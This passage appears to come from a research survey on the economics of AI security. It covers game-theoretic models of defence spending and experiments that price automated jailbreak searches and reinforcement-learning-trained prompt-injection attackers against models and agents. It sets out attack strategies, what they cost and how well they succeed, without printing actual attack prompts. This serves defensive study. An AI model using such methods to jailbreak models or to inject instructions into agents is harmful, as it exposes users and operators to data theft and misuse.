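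Bono proves that, under certain conditions, there is at most one stable outcome in which both sides invest, and that if the equilibrium is unique, both sides will reach it wherever they start. One sufficient condition is that attackers' spending, a, erodes defences gradually, no faster than 1/(1 + βa), where β is a constant. A filter that loses accuracy as attackers learn about it might meet this condition, but one that fails completely once someone finds a universal jailbreak probably doesn't.

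### Sharing what defenders see

Attackers can often reach an agent in several ways, such as through its email, a shared calendar or the web pages it reads. Each is an *attack surface*. In Bono's benchmark case, the defender has a fixed capacity to process warnings and must divide it among n similar surfaces. A number γ, from 0 to 1, measures how much a warning on one surface helps to detect attacks on the others. Before either side has invested, the arms race ratio is:

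R₀n / [1 + γ(n − 1)]

R₀ is the ratio for a single surface. If R₀ is 0.5, the defender of one surface has a clear advantage. With ten surfaces and no sharing, the ratio rises to 5, and the attacker has the advantage. If γ is one half, the ratio for ten surfaces falls to 0.91. With full sharing, it is 0.5 for any number of surfaces.

Even with full sharing, each additional surface gives the attacker another chance to get in, so the overall risk of a breach grows with the number of surfaces, just as it does when an attacker keeps trying the same target. Bono says full sharing completely neutralises the attacker's advantage from additional surfaces, but this is true only of the ratio.

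The benchmark also assumes a fixed capacity, which is realistic when human analysts have to read every warning. If software reads the warnings instead and a firm can cheaply run more of it, adding surfaces doesn't dilute the defence, and the ratio stays at R₀ even without sharing. Sharing still helps in that case, but it no longer determines whether the defender wins. Bono also doesn't model the cost of sharing.

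Those results follow mathematically from the model. The paper also has a theorem about deterring complicated attacks that span several surfaces, but it assumes most of what it concludes. It assumes that such attacks make money when the defender connects no warnings, that they lose money when the defender connects enough warnings, and that profit falls steadily in between. It then concludes that profit reaches zero at some point.

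Bono's argument about many separate defenders is informal, as the paper acknowledges. Some attacks can be detected only by comparing warnings from many organisations. A shared detection system that does this is a *public good*, meaning that everyone who uses it benefits, whoever paid for it. Suppose 1,000 firms could each spend $1,000 on reporting attacks, and each firm's reports were worth $5 to every firm, including itself. If all of them reported, each would gain $4,000 after costs. But a firm deciding alone would pay $1,000 to receive $5 from its own reports, so none would report.

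Bono also expects firms to spend too much on their own protection, because some of its benefit comes from diverting attackers to other firms. This assumes that attackers choose among targets. A mass attacker who can reach everyone for almost nothing will attack well-defended firms along with the rest, so defending one firm doesn't divert attacks to others. The case for sharing is at least as strong against mass attacks, because when many firms run the same model, a report from one could lead to a repair for all. The model's supplier may also have a reason to pay for the repair, since it can spread the cost over its customers.

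### Finding and repairing every attack

Subhabrata Majumdar and Rajlakshmi Chavan, in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask whether a defender who keeps testing and repairing will eventually have nothing left to repair. For a fixed, finite set of attacks, they prove that this happens with probability 1 if three conditions hold:

- In every round of testing, each attack that still works has at least some minimum chance ε of discovery, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
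- The defender repairs every discovered weakness before the next round.
- Later updates never undo earlier repairs.

The proof also bounds how long this takes. The chance that a given attack escapes discovery for t rounds is at most (1 − ε)^t. If N is now the number of attacks, not targets, the chance that at least one still works after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t.

For 1,000 attacks and 95% assurance, this has to fall to 0.05. Majumdar and Chavan give a simplified formula, ln(N/0.05)/ε, which yields 991 rounds if ε is 0.01 and 100 rounds if it is 0.1. The exact bound gives 986 and 94. The number of attacks matters much less than the chance of finding them. With a million attacks and ε at 0.01, the defender needs 1,682 rounds, only 70% more than for 1,000 attacks.

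A repair that stops a whole family of similar attacks saves far more time than one that stops a single attack. Suppose each round tests one of the 1,000 attacks at random. If every repair stops only the attack that prompted it, stopping them all takes about 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks belong to ten equal families and each repair stops a whole family, stopping them all takes about 29 rounds on average.

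Unreliable repairs only slow this down, as long as the defender gets another chance to find the same weakness. If half of all repairs fail, the defender needs about twice as many rounds. Updates that undo old repairs are worse, because the defender never finishes repairing. If ε is 0.1 and each round's update has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reopening each repaired weakness, about ten of the 1,000 attacks will work at any given time, however long the testing continues.

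The set of possible attacks can also grow. Majumdar and Chavan give the example of models that accept longer inputs, which allow attacks that would not have fitted before. Under similar conditions, the defender still eventually stops each attack, but may never have stopped all of them at once. If two new attacks become possible every day and the defender stops one a day, in order of arrival, it will stop attack number 1,000 on day 1,000, when another 1,000 are waiting. An attacker needs only one of those, so knowing that every attack will eventually be stopped is little help in judging the risk today.

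### Deterrence that costs too much

Majumdar and Chavan then ask how much a defender should invest in testing and repair. They use a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a decision and the other responds. The defender moves first, investing in faster discovery of weaknesses before anyone exploits them and faster repair after someone does. The attacker sees both rates and decides how much effort to put into finding a weakness before the defender does.

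The attacker gives up when the discovery rate times the repair rate reaches vr/c. Here v is the gain per unit of time that the attack keeps working, r is how productive the search is, and c is the cost of a unit of effort. Faster repair deters attackers because it leaves them less time to profit. Cheaper effort raises the threshold, which makes attackers harder to deter.

In the paper's baseline example, the discovery and repair rates both start at 1, their product must reach 4 to deter the attacker, and a defender who buys nothing more expects to lose 4 units of money. If raising the discovery rate by 1 costs 2 units and raising the repair rate by 1 costs 6, the cheapest deterrence costs 5.86, so the defender should accept the loss of 4. If the prices are 1.5 for discovery and 2 for repair, deterrence costs 3.43, which is less than 4, but the defender does better by spending 1.40, mostly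 on faster repair, and expecting to lose another 1.63, for a total of 3.03. If discovery costs 1 and repair costs 6, deterrence costs 3 and is the best choice.

Cheap attacks make repair a better investment than discovery. In one of the paper's experiments, the attacker's effort costs an eighth of its baseline price, and the defender pays 0.6 units to raise the discovery rate by 1 or 1.2 units to raise the repair rate by 1. With no extra spending, the expected loss is 6.59. The best spending on discovery alone reduces the total cost only to 6.57, because the attacker will probably still find a weakness first. Spending on faster repair instead reduces it to 4.10. These parameters are illustrative, but the result suggests that a defender facing automated attackers may do better to shorten the patch window than to try to find every attack first.

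### More capable agents, more to defend

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that chooses both how widely to use AI and how much to defend it, but includes no attacker who responds. Every unit of AI deployed gives attackers another way in. The damage from a breach rises with λ, which measures how costly breaches are for the firm, and with θ, the capability of the AI. Capability increases the damage because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems more access to data and more power to act.

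If λθ is greater than 1, the firm should buy √(λθ) − 1 units of defence per unit of AI deployed, which makes the probability of a breach 1/√(λθ). At λθ = 4, the firm buys one unit of defence per unit of AI and faces a 50% chance of a breach. At λθ = 9, it buys two and faces a 33% chance. Although a breach is less likely, the total cost of defence and expected damage rises from 3 to 5 per unit of AI.

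This can produce what Choi calls the *deployment paradox*, in which a firm uses less AI after the AI gets better. When λθ is greater than 1, the best amount to deploy is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), where μ measures how well prepared the organisation is to use AI. Productivity rises at a constant rate as capability increases, but the security cost rises fastest at first, so it outpaces the productivity gain while θ is below λ.

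Choi illustrates this with IBM's 2024 figures for the average cost of a data breach, $9.77 million in healthcare and $4.88 million across all industries. With λ set to 2 for healthcare, the best level of deployment falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then rises again but is still only 1.34 at a capability of 4. In retail, where breaches cost less than average, the best level rises throughout. The units are arbitrary, and Choi doesn't present these levels as estimates of firms' actual AI use.

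A firm can escape the paradox by giving a better model no more access than the old one, so that the damage it can cause doesn't grow. Choi cites a survey in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than they needed, but this doesn't show that firms are more careless with better models. Better models might also be harder to fool, which would offset some of the extra damage. Choi's model doesn't allow for this, since capability affects the probability of a breach only by leading the firm to buy more defence.

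### How much to spend

The share of the expected loss that is worth spending on defence varies widely between models. For the two papers in which the attacker responds, the table gives the range across the examples above.

| Model | Does the attacker respond? | Best spending, as a share of the loss expected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Loeb | No | Less than 37% |
| Willemson | No | Up to nearly 50%, or nearly 100% with one condition relaxed |
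| Choi | No | At most 25% |
| Ebel and Mitra | Yes | 0% to 96% |
| Majumdar and Chavan | Yes | 0% to 75% |

Choi's defender stays within Gordon and Loeb's cap of 37% of the expected loss because, for a given deployment, it faces the same kind of problem as the firm in their model. It spends 25% of the expected loss at λθ = 4 and 22% at λθ = 9. If the attacker responds to the defender's spending, there is a threshold beyond which attacks stop, and reaching it can be worth most of the expected loss. If the threshold is out of reach, it may be better to spend little or nothing. A firm that follows the 37% rule could therefore spend far too little or far too much.

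Bono's model gives no such percentages because it does not specify how many units of AI a given sum of money buys. Bono argues that when attackers respond to defences, the best level of defence is higher than in Gordon and Loeb's model, but the formulas also allow it to be lower. If attackers can erode defences far enough, the first unit of defence prevents less loss than it costs, and the defender should buy none.

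All these percentages depend on quantities that the papers assume rather than measure. Willemson points out there is no reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's families of formulas describes a real defence. Bono doesn't estimate how quickly attackers' spending erodes defences, though the arms race depends on it. Choi says no dataset records how much authority firms give to AI systems of different capability.

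The chance of discovery, ε, is especially hard to measure because it has to hold for attacks that nobody has found yet. A firm could plant known weaknesses and count how many its testers find, but the unknown ones may be harder to spot. It should be easier to check whether repairs persist. A firm could save every attack that led to a repair and rerun them all after each update. Majumdar and Chavan call for long-term studies of how often updates bring old failures back. If this happens often, the defender has to keep paying for the same protection, and a budget that counts each repair only once will be too low.

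## Experiments: the price of automated jailbreak search

Researchers can measure some of the quantities that theorists have to assume. They run a program that searches for jailbreaks, add up the cost of the search and count how often the jailbreaks work. These prices matter for manipulation because an attacker who wants a commercial model to write lures may have to jailbreak it first. The search also resembles the automated search for prompt injections. However, most of the experiments test models that answer questions rather than agents that take actions.

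### Why a success rate is not a price

Papers on jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that a model answers within a fixed number of attempts. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models with the same rate can take very different amounts of effort to break. One model writes a defamatory article at the first request, and another refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. If the test allows ten attempts, both have a success rate of 100%, although breaking the second takes ten times the effort.

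Repeated attempts are also risky, because each one gives the target's owner another chance to notice the attack. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) proposes deducting up to 20% from each success, depending on how many extra calls to the target it took. On three small models, the score of an attack that ran for 250 steps fell by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while an attack that used a single attempt lost nothing. Menon and Cheng chose the 20% themselves and did not measure how often real monitoring catches an attacker.

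The risk of detection can matter more than the cost of the attempts. If the owner has a 1% chance of closing the attacker's account after each failure, an attack that works on 11.4% of attempts has a 93% chance of succeeding before the account closes, while one that works on 0.3% of attempts has a 23% chance. Attack success rates of 11.4% and 0.3% were the highest and lowest among 24 models in a November 2026 contest on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests.

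Experts' time is another measure of price. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. At an assumed $100 an hour, the cost rose from about $17 to $700, though the testers still broke every system they tried.

A jailbreak's usefulness matters too. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by what capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use.

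### A price in dollars

The most detailed prices come from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), in which the nonprofit research group FAR.AI tested four companies' flagship models as of mid-July 2026. The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million attacks. A program tested 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The full test had 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

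Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Each jailbreak found cost an average of about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Testing a combination cost roughly $4 to $5 on either model.

These averages aren't quite what an attacker would pay, because an attacker may need only one universal jailbreak and wants to be sure that it works. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the expected cost of finding and confirming one in a given domain. With their standard settings, it is:

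c × (8 + 95s) × m × r

The price of one attempt, c, depends on the length of the text and the developer's rates. The attacker tries every combination eight times and drops it if fewer than four attempts work. The remaining fraction, s, gets another 95 attempts per combination, because it takes about 103 in total to be reasonably confident that a jailbreak's success rate is above 75%. The average number of attempts per combination is therefore 8 + 95s.

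The third factor, m, is the average number of combinations the attacker tries to find one that passes both tests, so it is 50 if one in 50 passes. The last factor, r, corrects for near-duplicates. It rises above 1 when the successful combinations resemble each other, because ten variations on one idea amount to a single weakness, which is harder to find than ten separate ones.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 10% of combinations survive the first eight attempts and get the full 103, and one combination in 50 is universal. The attacker then spends $1.75 per combination and $87.50 in all, or $175 if duplication doubles the length of the search. Giving every combination in that longer search the full 103 attempts would cost $1,030.

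The table gives the estimates for the two weaker models, with and without the preliminary test of eight attempts.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5, no preliminary test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no preliminary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
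| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The preliminary test cuts the price by a factor of about 5 to 11. Without it, the attacker spends most of the money confirming that bad combinations perform poorly.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at a plain average of $24 per universal jailbreak. In the longer calculation, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok was jailbroken, at $206. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same idea, and the plain average counts each one separately.

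The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results give only a lower bound on the cost, $14,200 in every domain. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work. Timm and colleagues convert a limit of this kind into a minimum average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less. The bound is the same wherever the search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini, so it can't show which of these safeguards is strongest. There may be no universal jailbreak among the combinations, in which case no amount of spending on this search would find one.

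Expert guidance made a large difference where the safeguards were already weak. The red-teamer's 500 combinations included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok (77%, compared with 6.3% for random attacks) and 231 for Gemini (46%, compared with 1.8%). At these rates, testing costs very little per success, and the main expense is the expert's time, which the dollar figures leave out. The expert found nothing that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five domains, expert and random attacks did well on nearly the same pairings (rank correlation 0.93), which suggests that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

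The prices also leave out the cost of building the toolkit. If an attacker had to spend $20,000 on programmers first, the difference between $58 and $278 would hardly matter, but an extra $14,200 still would. On the other hand, the automated judges missed 24% of the successes that human reviewers identified and wrongly counted 2% of the failures as successes, so there were probably more universal jailbreaks than reported. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate.

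Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive search, in which a program keeps revising an attack in response to the target, because running it on so many combinations would have cost too much. They note that adaptive search can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated search that found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's safeguards for about $330 and OpenAI's for about $210. This followed months of development and used accounts exempt from banning. The leaderboard's $14,200 therefore can't be used to estimate what a skilled adaptive attacker would pay.

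FAR.AI's July prices are already for older models, though it plans to update the leaderboard as new ones appear. In Gray Swan's tests of models from November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of succeeding with Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance with GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the chances were 6.2% and 2.9%. These per-attempt success rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, which measure the cost of finding an attack that works across a whole domain.

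### A price in computing

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the attacker's effort in arithmetic operations, which don't depend on prices. For budgets of up to ten attempts, they calculate the share of harmful requests on which an attack has worked and the average computation used per request. *Compute to 50% risk* is that average at the smallest budget for which the share reaches one half. It includes the computation used by the target, any model that helps the attacker, and a separate model that judges the answers. If the share never reaches one half, the value is infinite.

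The experiments tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, on 200 harmful requests. Size means the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. The table gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in trillions of operations, with the success rate after ten attempts in brackets.

| Parameters | Gradient attack | Rewriting by another model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
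| 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

The price of the gradient attack, which changes the input based on a model's internal workings, rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest. The price of the template attack, which fits requests into ready-made texts, rose only 2.8-fold. Attackers can choose the cheaper method, so a successful attack costs only as much as the template attack. A developer who tested the largest model only with the gradient attack would overestimate that cost by a factor of nearly 18.

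Even the 20-fold rise in price is mostly explained by model size, so it doesn't show that the largest model is much harder to jailbreak. The gradient attack runs the target many times at each step, and the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. The price would therefore have risen about 15-fold even if both models were equally resistant, which leaves a factor of only about 1.3 for extra resistance.

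These attacks are cheap to run. Running either of the two simpler attacks on 200 requests took half an hour to an hour on a single graphics processor, and the gradient attack took 3 to 10 hours. At $1 per processor-hour, the simpler attacks cost at most half a cent per request and the gradient attack at most 5 cents.

More training can reduce the computation needed to attack a model. On Tulu 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, the template attack took 52.4 trillion operations after the model had learned from example answers, 40.9 trillion after the next stage of training and 25.7 trillion on the final version. Safety training can also have mixed results. A safety-trained version of another model, Qwen3-4B, took 16% more computation to break with templates than the ordinary version. But the gradient attack, which never succeeded on half of the requests against the ordinary version,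 did so against the safety-trained one with 189 trillion operations.

These experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and no more than ten attempts, and none of the attacks was designed to get around a particular defence. Commercial models have extra safeguards and usually hide the internals that a gradient attack needs. The comparison between cheap and expensive attacks is therefore more useful than the prices themselves.

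### Paying for a better attacker

An attacker can also spend more on the model that does the searching. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of models, in which one model tried to get the other to answer 50 harmful requests. The attackers used four published methods and had up to 25 attempts per request. The paper measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

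More capable models were more successful attackers, and their success rate rose almost linearly with their score. They were also harder to break as targets. The success rate of even the best attack on each target fell slowly as the target's score rose, then sharply once the target scored above 62%, the strongest attacker's score.

Panfilov and colleagues summarise this with a *capability gap*, δ. They convert each model's score x into ln(x/(1 − x)) and subtract the target's value from the attacker's. If p is the attack success rate, the typical curve is:

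ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.73δ − 0.79

When the two models are evenly matched, δ is 0 and the attack works on 31% of requests. An attacker with a score of 62% facing a target with 85% would succeed on 5%. If the attacker could rent a model that also scored 85%, the rate would return to 31%, and the better model would be worth using even if each attempt cost up to six times as much. This estimate extrapolates the curve beyond the evidence, because the study used frontier models only as targets.

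Renting may also be complicated, because models with safety training usually refuse to attack other models. Panfilov and colleagues first removed the safeguards from their 22 attackers, which is possible when the files are public. Someone renting a closed model would have to jailbreak it first. Judging by the prices for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this could be cheap, but Timm and colleagues did not test requests to write jailbreaks.

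A strong open-weight model avoids that problem. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) reported success rates of 98% to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every domain tested. A public jailbreak for the previous version worked unchanged, so the attacker's search cost was practically zero. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of this model to write many of their test requests. F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), from a company that sells security products, finds that open models are catching up with closed ones in capability. Any protection that a target gets from being more capable than its attackers may therefore last only until the next strong open model is released, and Panfilov and colleagues advise retesting deployed systems each time.

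Greater capability may not protect a model much against jailbreaks. In the tests that Davies describes, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted them. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, four early Llama models resisted far better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, and the typical curve either excluded them or fitted them badly. The two sets of results may differ because a target's capability matters against weak automated attackers, while its developer's safety work matters more against experts.

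Panfilov and colleagues expect human attackers to become less effective as models overtake them. But in a comparison from later in 2025, people still did better than an automated search.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates, often from tests with a fixed list of known attacks. In the new tests, attackers kept changing their attempts in response to the defence, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

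Two defences that give the agent clearer instructions had allowed as few as 1% of the standard attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The MELON defence runs the agent a second time without the user's request to see whether it takes the same actions. Attackers who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and those with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time. If the search cost the same in both cases, keeping the design secret would raise the cost per success by only 25%.

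Nasr and colleagues didn't calculate what the attacks cost. They allowed a large amount of computing because they wanted to know whether anyone could break the defences, not how cheaply. They argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can beat it in a day. But such a defence may still be useful to a defender on a budget. If the attacker needed 100 processors at $2 an hour each, a day would cost $4,800, far more than the attacker could gain from one agent that can pay out at most $500. If the same attack worked on 1,000 such agents, though, the search would cost only $4.80 per agent. A defence that makes attackers search again for every target is therefore much more valuable than one that makes them search only once.

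On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a human contest together succeeded on all of them. The number of participants makes the comparison uneven, but the results still mean that a defence can pass an automated test and have weaknesses that people will find.

### Where more attempts stop paying

In practice, attackers don't know the chance that an attempt will work, and every failure is a reason to lower their estimate. Further attempts can therefore stop being worth the money, which wouldn't happen if the chance were known and constant. Suppose an attacker starts with no idea how many combinations work. After n failures in a row, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one works is 1/(n + 2). If testing a combination costs $5 and a universal jailbreak is worth $5,000, the attacker should give up after about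 1,000 failures.

This attacker would need about 16 random combinations on average against Grok 4.5. Against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacker would probably spend the whole $5,000 and find nothing, and would do better to switch much earlier to another method or model, if one were available.

Testing each combination more thoroughly stops saving money even sooner. Timm and colleagues estimate that the median price across Grok's five domains rose from $122 with three preliminary attempts per combination to $323 with 30.

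Searching on a stand-in model is limited instead by how well the attacks transfer to the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed gradient attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and then tried them on Qwen3-8B, a newer model about 16 times as large. The success rate on Qwen3-8B rose quickly to 15%, then stopped rising with more computing within the ten steps tested. To do better, an attacker needs a closer copy of the target or a different attack.

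The hundredfold difference in price between developers depends partly on the measure, because it compares Grok's plain average of $58 with a lower bound from the longer calculation. When both figures come from the longer calculation, the bound is 69 to 139 times Grok's price, depending on the domain, and 24 to 46 times Gemini's. The real differences could be larger, since it is unknown how far the stronger models' prices are above the bound.

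The developers of Grok and Gemini probably put more work into safeguards for biology. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on either model, but it found them for chemistry at $102 and $307. The search may have overlooked some in biology, because the judges missed a third of the true successes there. Differences in intelligence are an unlikely explanation, since the same model was answering in both domains. Expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, even though Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker in every other domain.

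Timm and colleagues credit the two strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, in which separate checks cover the request, the model's reasoning and the answer. If one check lets through 10% of attacks, an attacker needs ten tries on average. With three such checks that fail independently, the attacker needs 1,000, which makes the attack a hundred times as expensive. But real checks tend to share weaknesses, and Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters with adaptive attacks, so the gain is likely to be smaller against a skilled attacker.

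Developers can copy these methods, and those with weak defenses may catch up. Grok 4.5 entered F5 Labs' security ranking at the bottom in August 2026, but the later Grok 4.7 High is third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. Until the weakest developers catch up, an attacker who needs a model to write lures can use whichever is cheapest to jailbreak. Someone attacking an agent must fool the model it runs on, so the agent's owner can benefit from a well-defended model even while others remain cheap to break.

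## Experiments: attackers trained to inject instructions

Most automated jailbreak searches start from scratch on every target. An attacker can instead train a model to write attacks, so that what it learns from one target helps with the next. Researchers have trained such models to write prompt injections, and OpenAI uses one to harden its own agents.

### How an attacker learns

The experiments train attackers with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The attacking model gets a goal, such as making an agent forward a private file, and writes an injection. A simulated victim, usually a copy of the target with a mock inbox or bank account, reads the injection while doing an ordinary task. The attacker scores 1 if the injection achieves the goal and 0 otherwise.

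A common form of reinforcement learning scores each attempt against others in the same batch by subtracting the batch's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one attempt in 15 works, it scores +3.7 and each failure scores −0.27, which pushes the model strongly towards whatever worked. If all 15 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that batch. When attempts succeed 1% of the time, all 15 fail in 86% of batches, so a strong defence also makes an attacker hard to train.

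Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, changed the training method so that the attacker learns more from its rare successes. They tested it against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open-weight model trained to ignore injections. Their attacker succeeded on 87% of single attempts, compared with 5% for one trained in the ordinary way.

Training this attacker took 15,000 queries to the target, a fixed cost that replaces the labour of inventing injections. If each query cost one cent, the queries would cost $150, the same as seven and a half hours of work at $20 an hour.

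### When training beats search

Yin and colleagues also counted the queries used by three search methods that start from scratch on each case, meaning each pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal. TAP explores a branching tree of attempts, PAIR revises attempts in a running conversation, and Strategy works through a list of known approaches. The trained attacker sends ten injections per case, and at least one worked in almost all of the 1,700 test cases.

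The last two columns of the table give the number of cases after which the trained attacker uses fewer queries per case and fewer queries per success, respectively.

| Search method | Queries per case | Success rate | Queries per success | Break-even, per case | Break-even, per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 48.3 | 11% | 439 | 392 | 35 |
| PAIR | 43.8 | 16% | 274 | 444 | 57 |
| Strategy | 114.2 | 21% | 544 | 144 | 29 |

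If each case is a separate target, training costs less per success than the cheapest search only if the attacker reaches at least 57 targets before the patch window closes. That takes about 14 hours at 100 targets a day and less than four minutes at 1,000 an hour, so training would be a bad investment for a mass attacker only if the repair were very fast. Training on a private copy uses none of the window, but training on the live product, with 15,000 queries at one per second, would take more than four hours and give the owner many queries to notice.

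Allowing one injection per target instead of ten raises the break-even point only slightly, from 57 targets to 64. The quality of the search matters more. PAIR used a small model with 4 billion parameters, and if a better model made it 60% more successful, the attacker would need about 94 targets to break even. Against an unprotected model, Strategy already succeeded in 99% of cases, which left training almost no room for improvement.

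More training can pay off too. Using 300 training cases instead of 100 raised the success rate of single attempts from 87% to 99%. If the rest of the training stayed the same, this took another 30,000 queries, or $300 at one cent per query. If each success is worth $10, the extra successes would cover that cost after 250 targets.

These query counts come from models that answer questions and summarise documents. Agents were harder to attack. AgentDojo, a benchmark with mock email, banking, travel and Slack accounts, checks whether the agent sent the message or moved the money. A single attempt by the trained attacker succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 24% against GPT-5-nano. The best ready-made template succeeded 23% and 2% of the time. Training the attacker on a wider range of tasks raised its success rate against GPT-5-nano to 52%. Yin and colleagues give no query counts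 for these tests, so the break-even point for agents is unknown.

### Training again for every target

Training is a fixed cost only if the attacker reuses the result. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a small model separately on each pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal, so all of the training was a marginal cost. They allowed up to 260 queries per pairing, which took about an hour and a half on one graphics processor, most of it spent waiting for the target to reply.

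The success rates below are shares of AgentDojo pairings. The last column is an upper limit, because training stopped early once an injection worked without disrupting the user's task.

| Target | Best template | Trained attacker | Queries per success, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% | 448 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% | 542 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% | 2,263 |
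| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking only) | 5.7% | 12.6% | 2,065 |

At $1 per processor-hour, a successful attack on GPT-5-nano would cost at most $13 plus the price of the queries. That is expensive for a mass attacker but trivial for someone targeting a valuable victim.

The templates could not adapt, so they are a weak comparison. Chen and colleagues also built an evolutionary search, which keeps the best attempts and varies them, and gave it the same models and number of queries. Training and search did about equally well against small open-weight models, with success rates of 42.5% and 40% on Qwen3-4B and 35% each on Gemma3-4B. On GPT-5-nano's banking tasks, training succeeded 36.6% of the time and search 13.9%. Training seems worthwhile mainly on difficult targets, as in the results for Meta-SecAlign-8B.

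An attacker can still try to reuse the finished injections on other models. In a test with eight pairings from all four areas of AgentDojo, injections developed on GPT-5-nano worked 48% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 56% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In another test, with one fixed goal and 16 banking tasks, they worked 45% of the time on GPT-4o-mini but only 1.7% on Gemini. An attacker who can't test on the real target therefore has little idea how often an injection will work.

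### How far search gets without training

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared TAP with a gradient attack on 80 AgentDojo pairings. Against Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded about 45% of the time and the gradient attack 23% to 24%, although TAP had access only to the target's responses, not its internal workings. TAP was also faster, taking 0.6 hours per run compared with 1.5 for the gradient attack.

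Access to the model's internals added very little. In tests on two of the four areas, Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient's suggestions with random ones, and the attack did no worse. It succeeded about 33% of the time with random suggestions, compared with 25% with the gradient's.

A search can also produce a reusable injection. TAP took 2.4 hours to find one injection meant for many tasks, four times as long as for a single task, and the success rates were about the same. The general injection therefore takes less search time per target when there are five or more targets. Against GPT-5, both kinds worked less than 5% of the time, but over four runs the general injections succeeded at least once on 30% of pairings, compared with about 14% for the tailored ones. The general injections failed completely on GPT-5's travel tasks, which the search had not included.

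Using a better attacking model helped most with these general injections. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker raised their success rate from 10.7% to 45.2% against Qwen3-4B and from 0.4% to 4.7% against GPT-5. For tailored injections, the rate rose from 36.6% to 44.6% against Qwen3-4B and from 2.8% to 4.5% against GPT-5. If an attacker targeting GPT-5 expects to earn the same from each success, it could pay nearly 12 times as much per attempt for the better model when using general injections, but only 1.6 times as much when using tailored ones.

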